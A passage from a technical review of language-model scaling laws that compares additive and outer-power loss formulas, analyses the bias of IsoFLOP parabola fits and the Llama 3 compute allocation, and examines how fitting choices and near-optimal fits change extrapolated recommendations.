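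*Practical Scaling Laws* adds an overfitting term, N^γ/D^δ, to the additive formula, so that a larger model can have a higher predicted loss on a small dataset. It also caps the total loss. Its formula approaches the additive one when the terms are small.

### The best allocation and the hundredfold claim

Raising a positive quantity to a positive power does not change where its minimum lies. At a fixed compute budget, the best model size under Skaling therefore follows from the same equation as under the additive formula, and the best ratio is

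D/N = (βB / αA)^(2/(α+β)) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β)).

Neither k nor E appears in the formula for the best number of tokens per parameter, but freeing k still changes that number because it changes the fitted values of the other constants. On the Farseer data, the best ratio grows as C^0.03 under the additive fit and shrinks as C^−0.11 under Skaling. The team also estimated the ratio without either formula, by fitting smooth surfaces to the runs in two ways. In those estimates it shrinks as C^−0.14 and C^−0.15, which supports Skaling for this dataset.

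The paper's main text says that the two recommended token-to-parameter ratios differ 100-fold at the compute used for frontier models, but its appendix gives a much smaller difference. At 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, the additive fit gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while Skaling and the smooth surfaces give 20 to 40, a 10- to 19-fold gap. The ratios scale with compute, C, with exponents of 0.03 and −0.11, so the gap widens as C^0.14. It would reach 100-fold only beyond 10^30 FLOPs, over a thousand times the compute reported for GPT-6 Astra.

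Even the smaller gap comes mostly from extrapolation. The largest run in the main Farseer grid used 4.1 × 10^21 FLOPs, almost 5,000 times less than the 2 × 10^25 that the appendix describes as one order of magnitude beyond the data. At that run's budget, the same exponents give a gap of three- to sixfold.

The change doesn't always go in the same direction either. On SK-Grid, Skaling's α is larger than its β, so the best ratio rises with compute, roughly as C^0.07. Videau and colleagues conclude that the interaction changes the allocation at large scale, but the direction depends on the data and the architecture.

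### Misfit in the Chinchilla runs

In the runs recovered from the Chinchilla paper, the interaction is weak, with Skaling's k at 0.77. Inside the fitted range, Skaling's error is 0.61%, against 0.63% for the additive formula. Its error is slightly lower on runs with more text (0.51% against 0.63%) and slightly higher on larger models (1.28% against 1.16%).

The formula most clearly fails to fit the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues dropped, which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and losses up to 70% above those of comparable models. The refitted formula doesn't predict gaps nearly that large. At 10^19 FLOPs, it predicts a loss only 29% above the best for that budget, even for a model trained on 245 million tokens, the fewest in the recovered data.

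These five runs trained large models on little text, which is one of the cases where an additive formula predicts too low a loss if k is below one. But the runs may have gone wrong for an unrelated reason. Videau and colleagues included all five in their fit, so they may account for much of the difference between the fitted k of 0.77 and 1. Refitting k to the other 240 runs would show how much.

The bend that Hoffmann and colleagues saw in their envelope is another sign that the additive formula may be wrong. The best model size seemed to grow more slowly at high compute, whereas the formula makes it an exact power law in compute. The floor E can bend the loss curve but doesn't affect the best model size.

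Skaling does too, so the outer power cannot explain this bend. A formula whose exponents vary with N, such as Farseer's, could produce it. Training settings poorly suited to the smallest models could also produce it, since Porian and colleagues showed that such settings can distort the best model sizes at low budgets. The bend is therefore a reason to distrust long extrapolations from small models under either formula, but it does not help us choose between them.

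The shape of the loss at a fixed budget gives more useful evidence. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reports that the loss rises more steeply on either side of the best model size than the additive formula predicts. It adds the correction

H/C^η × [log₁₀(D/D*)]²,

where D* is the best number of tokens for the budget and H and η are fitted constants. The correction is zero at D*, so it leaves the recommended allocation unchanged. Removing it raises the sum of squared errors over 671 runs from 0.061 to 0.273, which roughly doubles the typical error. The other constants stayed fixed in this comparison, so a fresh additive fit would probably do somewhat better.

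An outer power, k, can produce this extra steepness. In the additive formula, the allocation exponent and the rate at which the loss falls with compute together determine α and β, which, with the loss above E, determine how sharply the loss curves around the best size. Letting k differ from 1 loosens this connection. If the allocation exponent, the rate and the loss above E stay the same, the outer power multiplies the curvature by 1/k, or about 2.4 when k is 0.41.

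### The case for the simpler formula

*Neural Scaling Universality* defends the additive formula on theoretical grounds. It treats limited training, limited width and limited depth as distinct sources of loss, each with its own term, and predicts that interactions between them will be minor corrections in large, well-trained models. Its additive fits match both the Chinchilla and Farseer runs well, after it excludes Chinchilla runs with too little text. But the errors Videau and colleagues found in the Farseer data are only one or two percent of the loss, so they are easy to miss in a plot covering a wide range of losses.

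A practical argument for the additive formula is that its five constants are already hard to estimate. Adding a sixth, k, makes this harder because a change in k can be offset by a change in E. On the Farseer data, freeing k lowered E from 0.45 to 0.03, and Videau and colleagues warn against concluding that the loss floor is near zero. The additive formula is also accurate to about 0.8% inside the range of both modern datasets, which is enough for many purposes.

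The additive formula is not always as accurate at ordinary ratios when it is extrapolated. In another test on the Farseer data, the team grouped runs by tokens per parameter, held out the eight with the most compute in each of 14 groups, and fitted each formula to all the remaining runs. For ratios between 10 and 40, the additive formula's average error was 3.47% and Skaling's was 0.88%. A separate power law for each ratio, with a floor, did slightly better, at 0.77%. A simple curve through runs at one ratio can therefore be used to predict the loss at that ratio. But comparing a small model trained for a long time with a large one trained briefly requires a formula that covers the full range of model sizes and amounts of data, and for that the evidence favours the outer power.

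Comparing how well the two formulas fit the original runs cannot show which is right, because Skaling includes the additive formula as a special case and can always fit at least as well. The test needs larger runs that were not used in either fit. A team could fit both formulas to all runs below a certain compute budget, using the same program and the same Huber threshold, and then predict the losses of three kinds of larger run: small models with very long training, large models with short training, and large models with long training. If the interaction is real, the additive formula's errors on the third kind should be in the opposite direction from its errors on the first two.

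The split of compute between model size and data needs its own test, because a formula can predict losses well and still get the best model size wrong. On the Farseer setup, the best model sizes from the two fits would differ by a factor of two to three at 10^23 FLOPs. Training a model of each size, and one in between, would show which fit gives the better size, but Videau and colleagues did not do this.

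### How much the exponents depend on the data

Fits to different datasets give noticeably different exponents. The last column here is β/(α+β), calculated from the rounded values:

| Training runs | Formula | α | β | k | Allocation exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2024 refit | Additive | 0.35 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Farseer | Additive | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Farseer | Skaling | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
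| SK-Grid | Additive | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.48 |
| SK-Grid | Skaling | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| OpenEuroLLM | Additive | 0.28 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.47 |
| OpenEuroLLM | Skaling | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The allocation exponent ranges from 0.47 to 0.51 in the additive fits and from 0.42 to 0.55 in the Skaling fits. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, growth in the best model's size differs by a factor of 1.3 between the ends of the additive range and by about 2.5 between the ends of the Skaling range. So although Skaling predicts the loss better, it does not make the allocation more consistent across datasets.

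It is hard to say how much of the variation comes from the text. SK-Grid used 60% web text, 30% code and 10% mathematics, while the OpenEuroLLM runs used only web text, but their tokenizers, network designs and training settings also differed. Videau and colleagues warn that learning rate and batch size can change both the apparent interaction and the best ratio.

Comparisons within one study are more informative. In Farseer's runs on code, k was 0.77, compared with 0.41 on its main dataset, so the strength of the interaction may depend on the training text. DeepMind's allocation exponents for web text and code differed by only 0.03. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek that better data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. The text used for testing seems to matter less. Kaplan and colleagues tested the same models on books, Wikipedia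 and other text, and the loss fell with model size at nearly the same rate on each.

*Neural Scaling Universality* argues that the true exponents for both model size and tokens are one third for all current language models, and that the training data affects only the multipliers and the floor. The additive exponents in the table range from 0.24 to 0.37. Both OpenEuroLLM values are within about one standard error of one third. Farseer's 0.24 looks too low, but a lower floor can offset a lower exponent in a fit, so the measurements may not exclude one third.

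Even if the exponents are universal, the multipliers are not, and they set the best number of tokens per parameter. A team with new data can start from an allocation exponent near one half, with an uncertainty of at least 0.05, but it has to measure the best ratio of tokens to parameters itself.

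## Whether to fit parabolas or the whole loss surface

The IsoFLOP method does not need the additive formula, which is an advantage if that formula is wrong. The alternative is a parametric fit to the whole loss surface, which is the loss as a function of model size and training tokens. The IsoFLOP method has been more popular, but in March 2026 Czech and colleagues showed that its parabolas give biased estimates even on noise-free data.

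### Why many laboratories use parabolas

A parabola takes one line of code to fit, has a single best fit and needs no starting values. The parametric fit needs a numerical search, which stopped too early in the Chinchilla paper. The IsoFLOP method, which uses the parabolas, also has a reputation for working well with few training runs. Czech and colleagues list published uses of it by DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft, Amazon, Waymo and the Arc Institute, on data ranging from web text to DNA and health records.

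Fitting parabolas is less simple than it looks. Each parabola has three constants and the final power law has two, so DeepMind needed 29 fitted numbers for its nine budgets, compared with five for the parametric fit.

The two methods can use the same runs. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* notes that a reliable parametric fit needs runs at many ratios of tokens to parameters, including poor ones, and an IsoFLOP experiment supplies these. If the model sizes at one budget range from an eighth of the best size to eight times it, the ratio varies about 4,000-fold. Some teams therefore report both estimates, as Saunders and colleagues did for their spiking networks.

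### Why the lowest point moves

Suppose the additive formula is exactly true. At a fixed budget, the loss then depends only on how far the model is from the best size. With x = ln(N/N_opt), it is

L = E + K × (e^(−αx)/α + e^(βx)/β),

where K is the common value of αA/N^α and βB/D^β at the minimum. Expanding the exponentials gives

L = L_min + K(α + β) × [x²/2 + (β − α)x³/6 + …].

Close to the minimum, x is small, so the cubic term is negligible and the curve is nearly a parabola. Further out, the cubic term matters unless α = β. In that case all the odd terms vanish and the curve is symmetric about the best size, but it is still not a parabola.

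When α is larger than β, the loss rises faster below the optimal model size than above it. With the exponents printed in the Chinchilla paper, the increase in loss is 12% larger for a model 16 times too small than for one 16 times too large. A parabola is symmetric about its lowest point, so a least-squares fit shifts that point towards the side where the loss rises more slowly, which here means towards larger models.

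The size of the shift follows from the cubic term. For 15 model sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1/k to k times the best size,

ln(N_fitted / N_opt) ≈ 0.114 × (α − β) × (ln k)².

This expression does not include the budget, E, A or B, so every parabola is off by the same factor. The allocation exponent is still right, but the ratio of tokens to parameters is wrong at every budget.

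### The published Chinchilla surface

To isolate the effect, Czech and colleagues generated noiseless losses from the printed Chinchilla formula. They used five budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOPs and 15 model sizes at each, from a sixteenth of the true optimum to 16 times it. The fitted exponent for tokens was 0.548387, correct to six decimals. The intercept of the line, which is the base-10 logarithm of its multiplier, was −0.578092 instead of −0.555357. The error in the allocation follows from these two numbers:

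1. The difference between the intercepts is −0.022735.
2. 10^−0.022735 = 0.949, so the recommended number of tokens is 5.1% too low.
3. The budget fixes the product of tokens and parameters, so the model is 1/0.949 = 1.054 times the right size, or 5.4% too large.
4. The ratio of tokens to parameters is off by 0.949² = 0.90, or about 10% too low.

At 10^24 FLOPs, the formula's true optimum is 41 billion parameters and 4.04 trillion tokens, or 98 tokens per parameter. The parabolas give 44 billion parameters and 3.83 trillion tokens, or 88 per parameter.

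The paper reports an "intercept error" of 4.1% in this case. It defines the term as the factor by which the optimum moves, minus one, but 4.1% is the relative change in the logarithm, 0.0227/0.5554. That figure has no practical meaning because it depends on the unit used to count tokens. Counting them in billions would change the intercept to about −9.56 and the "error" to 0.2% without changing the recommendation.

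The example also uses the printed exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, which the 2024 refit replaced with 0.348 and 0.366. With the refit's values and the same grid, the expression above gives a model 1.6% too small. The bias from the shape of the curve is therefore probably minor for DeepMind's text and models. It is larger when the exponents differ more. If α is three times β, the same grid gives a token count 23% too low.

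### Grids that miss the minimum

These simulations centre every grid on the true optimum, which nobody knows before running the experiment. To see what happens when the guess is wrong, Czech and colleagues took a surface with α = β = 0.31, where centred grids give no error, and centred every grid on three times the optimal number of tokens.

A parabola fitted to a narrow grid matches the slope and curvature of the loss at the grid's centre, so finding its lowest point is one step of Newton's method from there, which goes most of the way to the true minimum. With sizes from half to twice the centre, the estimate was 4.0% too high. Widening the grid to between an eighth and eight times the centre reduced the error to 2.6%. Since the percentage error was the same at every budget, the exponent was again correct.

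The exponent is wrong when the offset changes with compute. In another simulation, the grid was centered on the best number of tokens at the lowest budget and drifted to three times the best number at the highest. The parabolas' lowest points drifted too, which changed the slope of the line through them. On the symmetric surface with the narrow grid, the exponent for tokens came out at about 0.504 instead of 0.500, which made the recommended number of tokens 6% too high at 10^24 FLOPs.

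A team can easily cause such a drift by choosing its model sizes from an older scaling law with the wrong exponent, or by reusing the same few sizes at every budget. Czech and colleagues saw grids with more points on one side of the minimum in the published curves from DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek, and the imbalance varied between budgets.

The online version of the study by Czech and colleagues tabulates how the two problems combine on the printed Chinchilla surface. These are the errors in the recommended number of tokens at 10^24 FLOPs:

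| Range of the grid | Centred on the optimum | Centred on 3 times the best tokens | Drifting to 3 times the best tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 2 | −0.3% | +7.1% | +11.6% |
| 1/4 to 4 | −1.3% | +5.7% | +9.8% |
| 1/8 to 8 | −2.9% | +3.4% | +6.9% |
| 1/16 to 16 | −5.1% | +0.2% | +3.1% |

Narrowing the grid reduces the error from the curve's asymmetry but makes the fit more sensitive to bad centring. The +0.2% result is nearly perfect only because two errors happened to cancel. A sensible remedy is to run a coarse grid first, then add models around the minimum it finds.

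### Wasted compute as a measure of error

Because the valley is flat at the bottom, a 5% error in model size wastes far less than 5% of the compute budget. Czech and colleagues measure this waste by taking the loss of the model that the faulty rule recommends, finding the smaller budget that would reach the same loss with the best allocation, and subtracting that budget from the actual one. They call the difference deadweight compute loss, after the economists' term for the value lost when a price is distorted.

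For modest errors under the additive formula, the wasted share of the budget is about

(α + β)/2 × (ln r)²,

where r is the factor by which the model size is off. With the printed Chinchilla exponents, the 5.4% error above wastes less than 0.1% of the compute. The worst case in the table, 11.6%, wastes about 0.4%. A factor of 1.6 wastes nearly 7%, because the cost grows with the square of the error.

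Under the additive formula, the share of compute wasted by a given error in model size does not depend on the budget. This qualifies a conclusion in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models. Meta found that the loss curves became flatter around their minima as compute grew, and concluded that the final model would be fairly robust to small changes in the allocation. That is right if the penalty is measured in nats, since the whole reducible part of the loss shrinks. But each nat of improvement also takes more compute at that scale, so the wasted percentage stays the same.

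Flatter valleys also make the minimum harder to find. According to the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla formula, the curvature falls by a factor of almost four between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOPs, the range of Meta's experiments. The same noise in the losses moves the lowest point nearly four times as far at the top of the range as at the bottom. The minima at the highest budgets strongly influence the slope of the fitted line, and they are also the least certain.

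### Llama 3's published points

Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters at a range of compute budgets, fitted a parabola at each budget and drew a power law through the parabolas' lowest points. Extrapolating this law to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters. But the constants printed in Meta's paper, an exponent of 0.53 for tokens and a multiplier of 0.29, give only 10.5 trillion tokens. With the same multiplier, an exponent of 0.537, which Czech and colleagues quote from Meta, gives 15.8 trillion.

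Czech and colleagues read the individual points off Meta's plot, as the 2024 Chinchilla replication had done with its source. They fitted parabolas to these points and got an exponent of 0.5368, which is good evidence that they had recovered both the data and the procedure. They then fitted the additive formula to the same points. The parabolas gave about 60% more tokens than this second fit, and a correspondingly smaller model. If Meta's token count is 60% too high, the best allocation is roughly 600 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, or 17 tokens per parameter instead of 41.

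Most of the gap comes from the exponent. The fitted surface has β/α of about 0.97, which implies an exponent of 0.508 for tokens. Meta's final budget is 3,800 times the largest one in the experiment. If the two lines cross in the middle of Meta's experimental budgets, the difference between 0.508 and 0.537 alone produces an excess of about 40% at the final budget.

By this estimate, Meta's allocation wasted 6.5% of the budget. Czech and colleagues put the cost at $1.4 million, with a 90% bootstrap interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. They assume $2 an hour for each H100, the type of chip Meta used, running at 50% of its peak speed. On those assumptions, the dollar figures, though not the percentage, appear to be half what they should be. Meta reports that 400 trillion operations a second was 41% of the chip's peak, so 50% is about 490 trillion. At that speed, 6.5% of the budget takes 1.4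 million chip-hours, which cost $2.8 million.

The interval for wasted compute runs from about 2% to 13%, which corresponds to 1.3 to 2 times the right number of tokens. The interval is not evidence of bias, because wasted compute can never be negative and random error in the parabolas would also put the whole interval above zero.

The simulations do not explain a discrepancy of this size either. When Czech and colleagues generated artificial data from their Llama 3 surface, with narrow grids that drifted to three times the optimum, fitting parabolas wasted only 0.2% of the budget. Since α and β are nearly equal for Llama 3, the shape of the curve causes almost no error. The discrepancy in the real data therefore came either from noise or from a problem worse than the simulated drift.

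The team filtered out duplicates, points far to one side of a minimum, isolated outliers, and whole budgets whose curvature was not clearly positive. Almost all the improvement came from the filters for lopsided grids and weak curvature. After filtering, the parabolas and the surface gave nearly the same allocation for Llama 3, and the waste was negligible. The problem was therefore concentrated in a few budgets with lopsided grids or weak curvature. Each parabola is fitted to a single budget, so data from other budgets cannot compensate for these flaws as they can in the parametric fit.

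The same filters worked less well on the Chinchilla points, cutting the estimated waste at Chinchilla's budget from 37.9% to 12.5%. For audio and multimodal models, whose exponents are often further apart, the team could only simulate data from published loss surfaces. In simulations with narrow, drifting grids, fitting parabolas wasted 8.0% of a Llama-sized budget for a model of audio and text, and 10.1% for a mixture-of-experts model of images and text.

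### Searching for two numbers instead of five

The parametric fit avoids the bias of the parabolas but is reputed to be unstable. Czech and colleagues remove most of this problem with variable projection, which Golub and Pereyra published in 1973. It applies to formulas where some of the constants enter linearly. O'Leary and Rust, in *Variable Projection for Nonlinear Least Squares Problems*, say it is more efficient and, more importantly, more likely to find the global minimum.

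In the Chinchilla formula, E, A and B enter linearly once α and β are fixed. Take α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A run with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens then gives the equation

L = E + 0.000871 × A + 0.001305 × B,

and every other run gives an equation of the same form. Ordinary linear regression finds the E, A and B with the smallest sum of squared errors, directly and without starting values. The procedure is as follows:

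1. Choose a grid of pairs (α, β), for example 32 values of each.
2. For each pair, solve the linear regression for E, A and B and record the sum of squared errors.
3. Start a local search from the best pair, solving the regression again at every step.

The search covers only α and β. A grid of 1,024 points samples two dimensions finely, but in five dimensions it allows only four values of each constant. The exponents usually lie between 0 and 1, whereas A and B can range over many orders of magnitude. The curvature also varies much less between directions. In one example, the ratio of the steepest to the flattest curvature was 3.5 × 10^11 for the five-constant problem and about 11 for the two exponents, so an optimizer searching over the exponents alone is unlikely to stop early along a flat direction.

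On noiseless data, variable projection recovered all five constants to within about 10^−7 percent. L-BFGS on all five constants was accurate to about 10^−5 percent with exact slopes and 10^−3 percent with slopes estimated numerically. All three are more precise than anyone needs. The earlier online version reported errors of up to 5% in α for L-BFGS with exact slopes, so careful implementation can evidently remove most of L-BFGS's disadvantage.

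The methods differ more on noisy data. In 9,216 simulated fits per method, with α three times β and drifting grids, the largest error in the allocation exponent was 34% with variable projection, 44% with Chinchilla's version of L-BFGS and 716% with parabolas. The first two had similar typical errors. The 716% error comes from harsh conditions, with as few as two budgets and four models at each, and noise up to four times the highest level the team took from real experiments. The true exponent was 0.25, so an estimate that far off would be above 2 or below −1, and any researcher would discard it.

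A fairer test of the parabolas used equal exponents, perfectly centred grids and realistic noise, so that no method was biased. The exponent estimated from parabolas still had about eight times the variance of the exponent from parametric fits, so a team using parabolas would need roughly eight times as many runs to get the same precision. This contradicts the claim that the IsoFLOP method makes better use of limited data, at least when the loss follows the additive formula.

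A drawback of variable projection is that its linear regression minimises squared errors in the loss itself, while the usual Chinchilla objective applies the Huber loss to errors in the logarithm of the loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei accept the criticism of the parabolas but point out that variable projection does not carry over directly to this objective. They also report that the logarithmic objective extrapolates better in their experience, though they have not tested this systematically. The choice of which runs to exclude also matters more with squared errors.

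Later software partly addresses the objection. The *vpnls* package, which also offers the Huber loss, comes from Open Athena, the foundation where three of the study's authors work. It can try every pair of exponents to two decimals in about 25 milliseconds, so it can't miss the minimum at that resolution. On five sets of runs, it reached a total objective 4% lower than a standard package did, and took less time. A team that wants the original objective can also start L-BFGS from the variable projection result.

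### How true the "true" surface is

The simulated losses are generated from the additive formula, which gives the parametric fit an advantage because it assumes that same formula. In the Llama 3 comparison, the reference is itself a fit to the same digitised points that caused problems for the parabolas. The 60% is therefore a difference between two estimates, and nobody has trained the 600-billion-parameter model to see which is closer. The agreement after filtering favours fitting the surface, but the team designed the filters to remove the conditions under which parabolas do badly.

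The Chinchilla points show how much such a reference can move. Each row of this table is a parametric fit to digitised points from DeepMind's runs, with the best allocation calculated for Gopher's budget:

| Fit | Runs | Objective | α | β | Best model size | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 240 | Huber, on logarithms | 0.348 | 0.366 | 72 billion | 18 |
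| Czech and colleagues | 217 | Squared error | 0.351 | 0.459 | 125 billion | 6 |
| Open Athena | 124 | Huber | 0.36 | 0.40 | 84 billion | 14 |

DeepMind's own parabolas gave 63 billion parameters, which wastes less than 1% of the compute if the first row is correct and about 17% if the second is. The choice of runs and objective therefore changes the estimated waste more than the bias found in the noiseless simulations does. For the same reason, the 37.9% figure for the unfiltered Chinchilla points doesn't measure the error in DeepMind's published line.

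If the loss needs an outer power, as the Skaling results suggest, the parametric fit has a bias of its own. The parabolas are less affected, because an outer power doesn't move the minimum of each valley and hardly changes the shift caused by unequal exponents. Adding the outer power to the parametric fit makes variable projection less convenient, because A and B no longer enter linearly. With a suitable change of variables, the search would involve four numbers instead of two.

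A flexible curve can locate the best model size at each tested budget without assuming a parabola or an additive law. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted L(N, D) with a small neural network and with kernel regression, which predicts each loss from nearby runs, and compared the results with the Chinchilla formula. A team still has to assume a power law to extrapolate beyond the tested budgets.

For a new study, the parametric fit with variable projection is the better default, and the parabolas can check it without new training runs. If the two recommend model sizes within about 20% of each other at the target budget, the choice between them affects only about 1% of the compute. If they differ by much more, the first things to check are whether each valley at the highest budgets has models on both sides of its minimum, and whether the recommendation holds when one of those valleys is left out.

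## How differently equally good fits can extrapolate

A team that fits the whole loss surface still has to choose a fitting objective, starting values, an optimiser and which losses to include from each run. Changing any of these takes minutes and needs no new training, but it can change the recommended model size tenfold or more. Even if the optimiser finds the best fit, the right size may remain uncertain, because quite different constants can match the same runs almost equally well.

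### How much teams report about their fits

Li and colleagues counted how many of the 51 papers in their survey include the details a reader would need to repeat the work:

| What the paper includes | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| A description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| A description of the evaluation | 29 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
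| Code for the analysis | 19 |
| The models' scores or saved checkpoints | 17 |

Readers can refit the law only for the last 17 papers. Fifteen papers don't explain how they count parameters or FLOPs, although differences in counting explain much of the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents. Papers that state the number of data points behind each law report from 4 to several hundred, usually fewer than 50. According to the survey's table, 25 of the 51 teams tested their laws, mostly by comparing predictions with the results of larger models.

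A full description of the fitting method doesn't guarantee a good fit. According to the same table, the Chinchilla paper reports its optimiser, objective, settings and starting values, and its authors validated their law. But the optimiser stopped too early. Other researchers could show that the constants were wrong only after recovering the losses from a figure.

### How far each choice moves the recommendation

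Li and colleagues also refitted the Chinchilla formula to three sets of runs: the 245 recovered from the Chinchilla paper, the runs of Porian and colleagues, and a new set of their own with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They changed one choice at a time and extrapolated each fit to Chinchilla's compute budget, at which DeepMind trained 70 billion parameters. These are the smallest and largest recommended models, rounded to one digit:

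| Choice varied | Recovered Chinchilla runs | Runs of Porian and colleagues | New runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 40 to 100 billion | 20 to 100 billion | 100 billion to 3 trillion |
| Objective | 100 to 200 billion | 10 to 30 billion | 1 to 3 trillion |
| Optimiser | 2 billion to 4 × 10^21 | 1 to 30 billion | 10 parameters to 3 trillion |

The extreme results in the last row come from optimisers that plainly failed, and nobody would act on them. The other rows are more worrying because their results look plausible. On the recovered Chinchilla runs, a search started from the published constants returned nearly the same constants, even though searching from the full grid of 4,500 starting points reached a lower objective. A team that used the published law as its only starting point would have wrongly concluded that the data confirmed it.

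Fits with a lower objective did not always give more sensible recommendations. On the new runs, searching from every grid point led to a recommendation of 3 trillion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens, or one token per hundred parameters. Searching only from the most promising grid point gave about 100 billion parameters. The full grid includes that point, so its best fit must have an objective at least as low, even though its recommendation is far less plausible.

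Including losses from the middle of training reduced the optimal model size predicted from the full grid to about 300 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found that the extra points often made fits more stable and brought them closer to the published Chinchilla law, though not reliably. But the extra points can also bias a fit, because these runs used cosine schedules, under which a loss measured mid-training is higher than it would be if the schedule ended at that point.

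The refits show how sensitive the answer is to fitting choices, but not which choice is best. Li and colleagues judged their fits mainly by how close they came to published laws, not by how well they predicted larger runs. That standard particularly favours fits that force α and β to be equal, because this fixes the allocation exponent at exactly one half regardless of the data. Extrapolating from the new runs to Chinchilla's compute budget was also extreme, since the largest run used about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOPs, less than a four-thousandth of that budget.

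### Local minima and near-optimal fits

The fitted constants can depend on such choices for two reasons. A search may settle in a local minimum and miss a better fit elsewhere, which a more thorough search can fix. The objective is also nearly flat along some directions, and no search can fix that, because different constants along those directions fit the runs almost equally well.

The near-optimal fits are all the sets of constants whose objective is within a chosen margin of the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei show that these fits can make very different predictions at larger scales. The researchers call this the Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman applied to models in 2001. The term comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

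Their clearest example uses artificial data. They generated ten losses between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOPs from a curve that falls as C^−0.47 at first and as C^−0.33 later, and added 2% noise. They designed this curve so that several laws would fit it well. They then fitted

L = E + A/C^α.

Two of the fits had objective values within 0.12% of each other. At 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, 300 times the largest budget in the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75. Across all fits within 1% of the lowest objective value, the predicted loss at that budget ranged from 0.12 to 0.24.

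The true curve gives a loss of 0.045 there, well below the entire range. The curve has no floor, but the fitted formula can match its bend only by including one. The range covers every near-optimal fit of the assumed formula but misses the true loss because the formula is wrong.

### A search that can rule out better fits

Mlodozeniec and Frei find the lowest value of the objective with branch and bound, a method that divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and discards any box that cannot contain the best fit. The method needs a quick way to calculate how good a fit in each box could be.

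They first rewrite the Chinchilla formula. If N₀ and D₀ are the smallest model size and token count in the data, the formula becomes

L = E + P × p^ln(N/N₀) + Q × q^ln(D/D₀),

where P = A/N₀^α, p = e^−α, Q = B/D₀^β and q = e^−β. The predictions are the same as before. P is now the loss from limited size for the smallest model. Since no run has N below N₀ or D below D₀, neither logarithm is negative, and raising any of the five constants can only raise the predicted loss or leave it unchanged.

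A box is a range for each constant. The lowest prediction anywhere in the box comes from setting all five constants to their lowest values, and the highest from setting them all to their highest. Take this box, and a run with ten times the smallest model size and 20 times the smallest token count:

| | E | P | p | Q | q | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest corner | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 2.48 |
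| Highest corner | 1.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 2.70 |

If the run's measured loss was 2.53 nats, some fit in the box might match it exactly. If it was 2.40, every fit in the box is at least 0.08 nats too high. The search uses this fact as follows:

1. Start with one box wide enough to hold all plausible constants.
2. For each run, find the smallest error that any fit in the box could have. Applying the Huber loss to these errors and averaging them gives a lower bound on the objective throughout the box.
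3. Calculate the actual objective at the two corners and remember the best fit so far.
4. Discard the box if its lower bound is no better than that fit.
5. Otherwise keep it. Take the kept box with the lowest bound, halve it along its widest side and repeat the steps for both halves.
6. Stop when the best fit so far is within the chosen tolerance of the lowest remaining bound.

The lower bounds are loose at first, because the constants that suit one run may not suit another, but they tighten as the boxes shrink. When the search stops, its result comes with a proof that no fit in the starting box beats it by more than the tolerance.

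A variant of the method finds the highest or lowest loss that any near-optimal fit predicts at a target budget. It examines the boxes with the most extreme predictions first and discards those that fit the runs too poorly. For the three-constant example above, each calculation took at most 45 seconds. The worst-case computation grows exponentially with the number of constants, and Mlodozeniec and Frei did not have enough compute to find tight prediction ranges for the five-constant Chinchilla formula, though they could still find the lowest value of its fitting objective.

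### Results on four real sets of runs

Mlodozeniec and Frei applied the method to four published sets of runs:

| Source | Runs fitted | Largest budget (FLOPs) | 300 times that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, recovered from a figure | 123 | 3.0 × 10^21 | 9 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3, recovered from a figure | 133 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Delphi, an open set of models | 81 | 3.6 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
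| Apple researchers | 149 | 3.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

They fitted each set with the standard Chinchilla recipe from 3,125 starting points, which left the objectives 2% to 180% above the minimum. They then looked for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well as the recipe's, and picked those with the highest and lowest predicted loss at 300 times the largest budget. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed between these two extremes by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

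These ranges come from an ordinary local search, so the full ranges can only be wider. All the predictions assume 20 tokens per parameter. They show how uncertain the loss is at that ratio, but not how uncertain the best allocation is.

A large increase in compute can lower the loss only slightly. According to the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla runs, raising compute 14-fold from 9 × 10^23 FLOPs lowers the loss by about 0.05 nats, or 3%, and raising it 146-fold lowers it by about 0.09 nats. An error of a few percent in the predicted loss is therefore enough to make compute estimates differ by factors this large.

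A forecast from one of the same four sources was far more accurate. Marin, the open project that trained the Delphi models, registered a forecast of the final loss of its largest run in advance. That run used 25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens and 10^23 FLOPs. The forecast was based on runs with about 300 times less compute, and it was within 0.2% of the actual loss. If loss falls with compute as in the Chinchilla refit, a 0.2% error in loss corresponds to a difference of only about 10% in compute.

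This success shows that a long extrapolation can work, but not that every fit to the smaller runs would have worked. Marin trained other large models that Mlodozeniec and Frei left out of their fits. Comparing the extreme fits' predictions with those models' results would show how much of the range a few larger runs can rule out.

### Searches that stop too soon

The baseline fit in this comparison may stop too early for the same reason the original Chinchilla fit did. Mlodozeniec and Frei average the Huber loss over the runs, which makes the objective very small, and they use L-BFGS-B with SciPy's default stopping rules.

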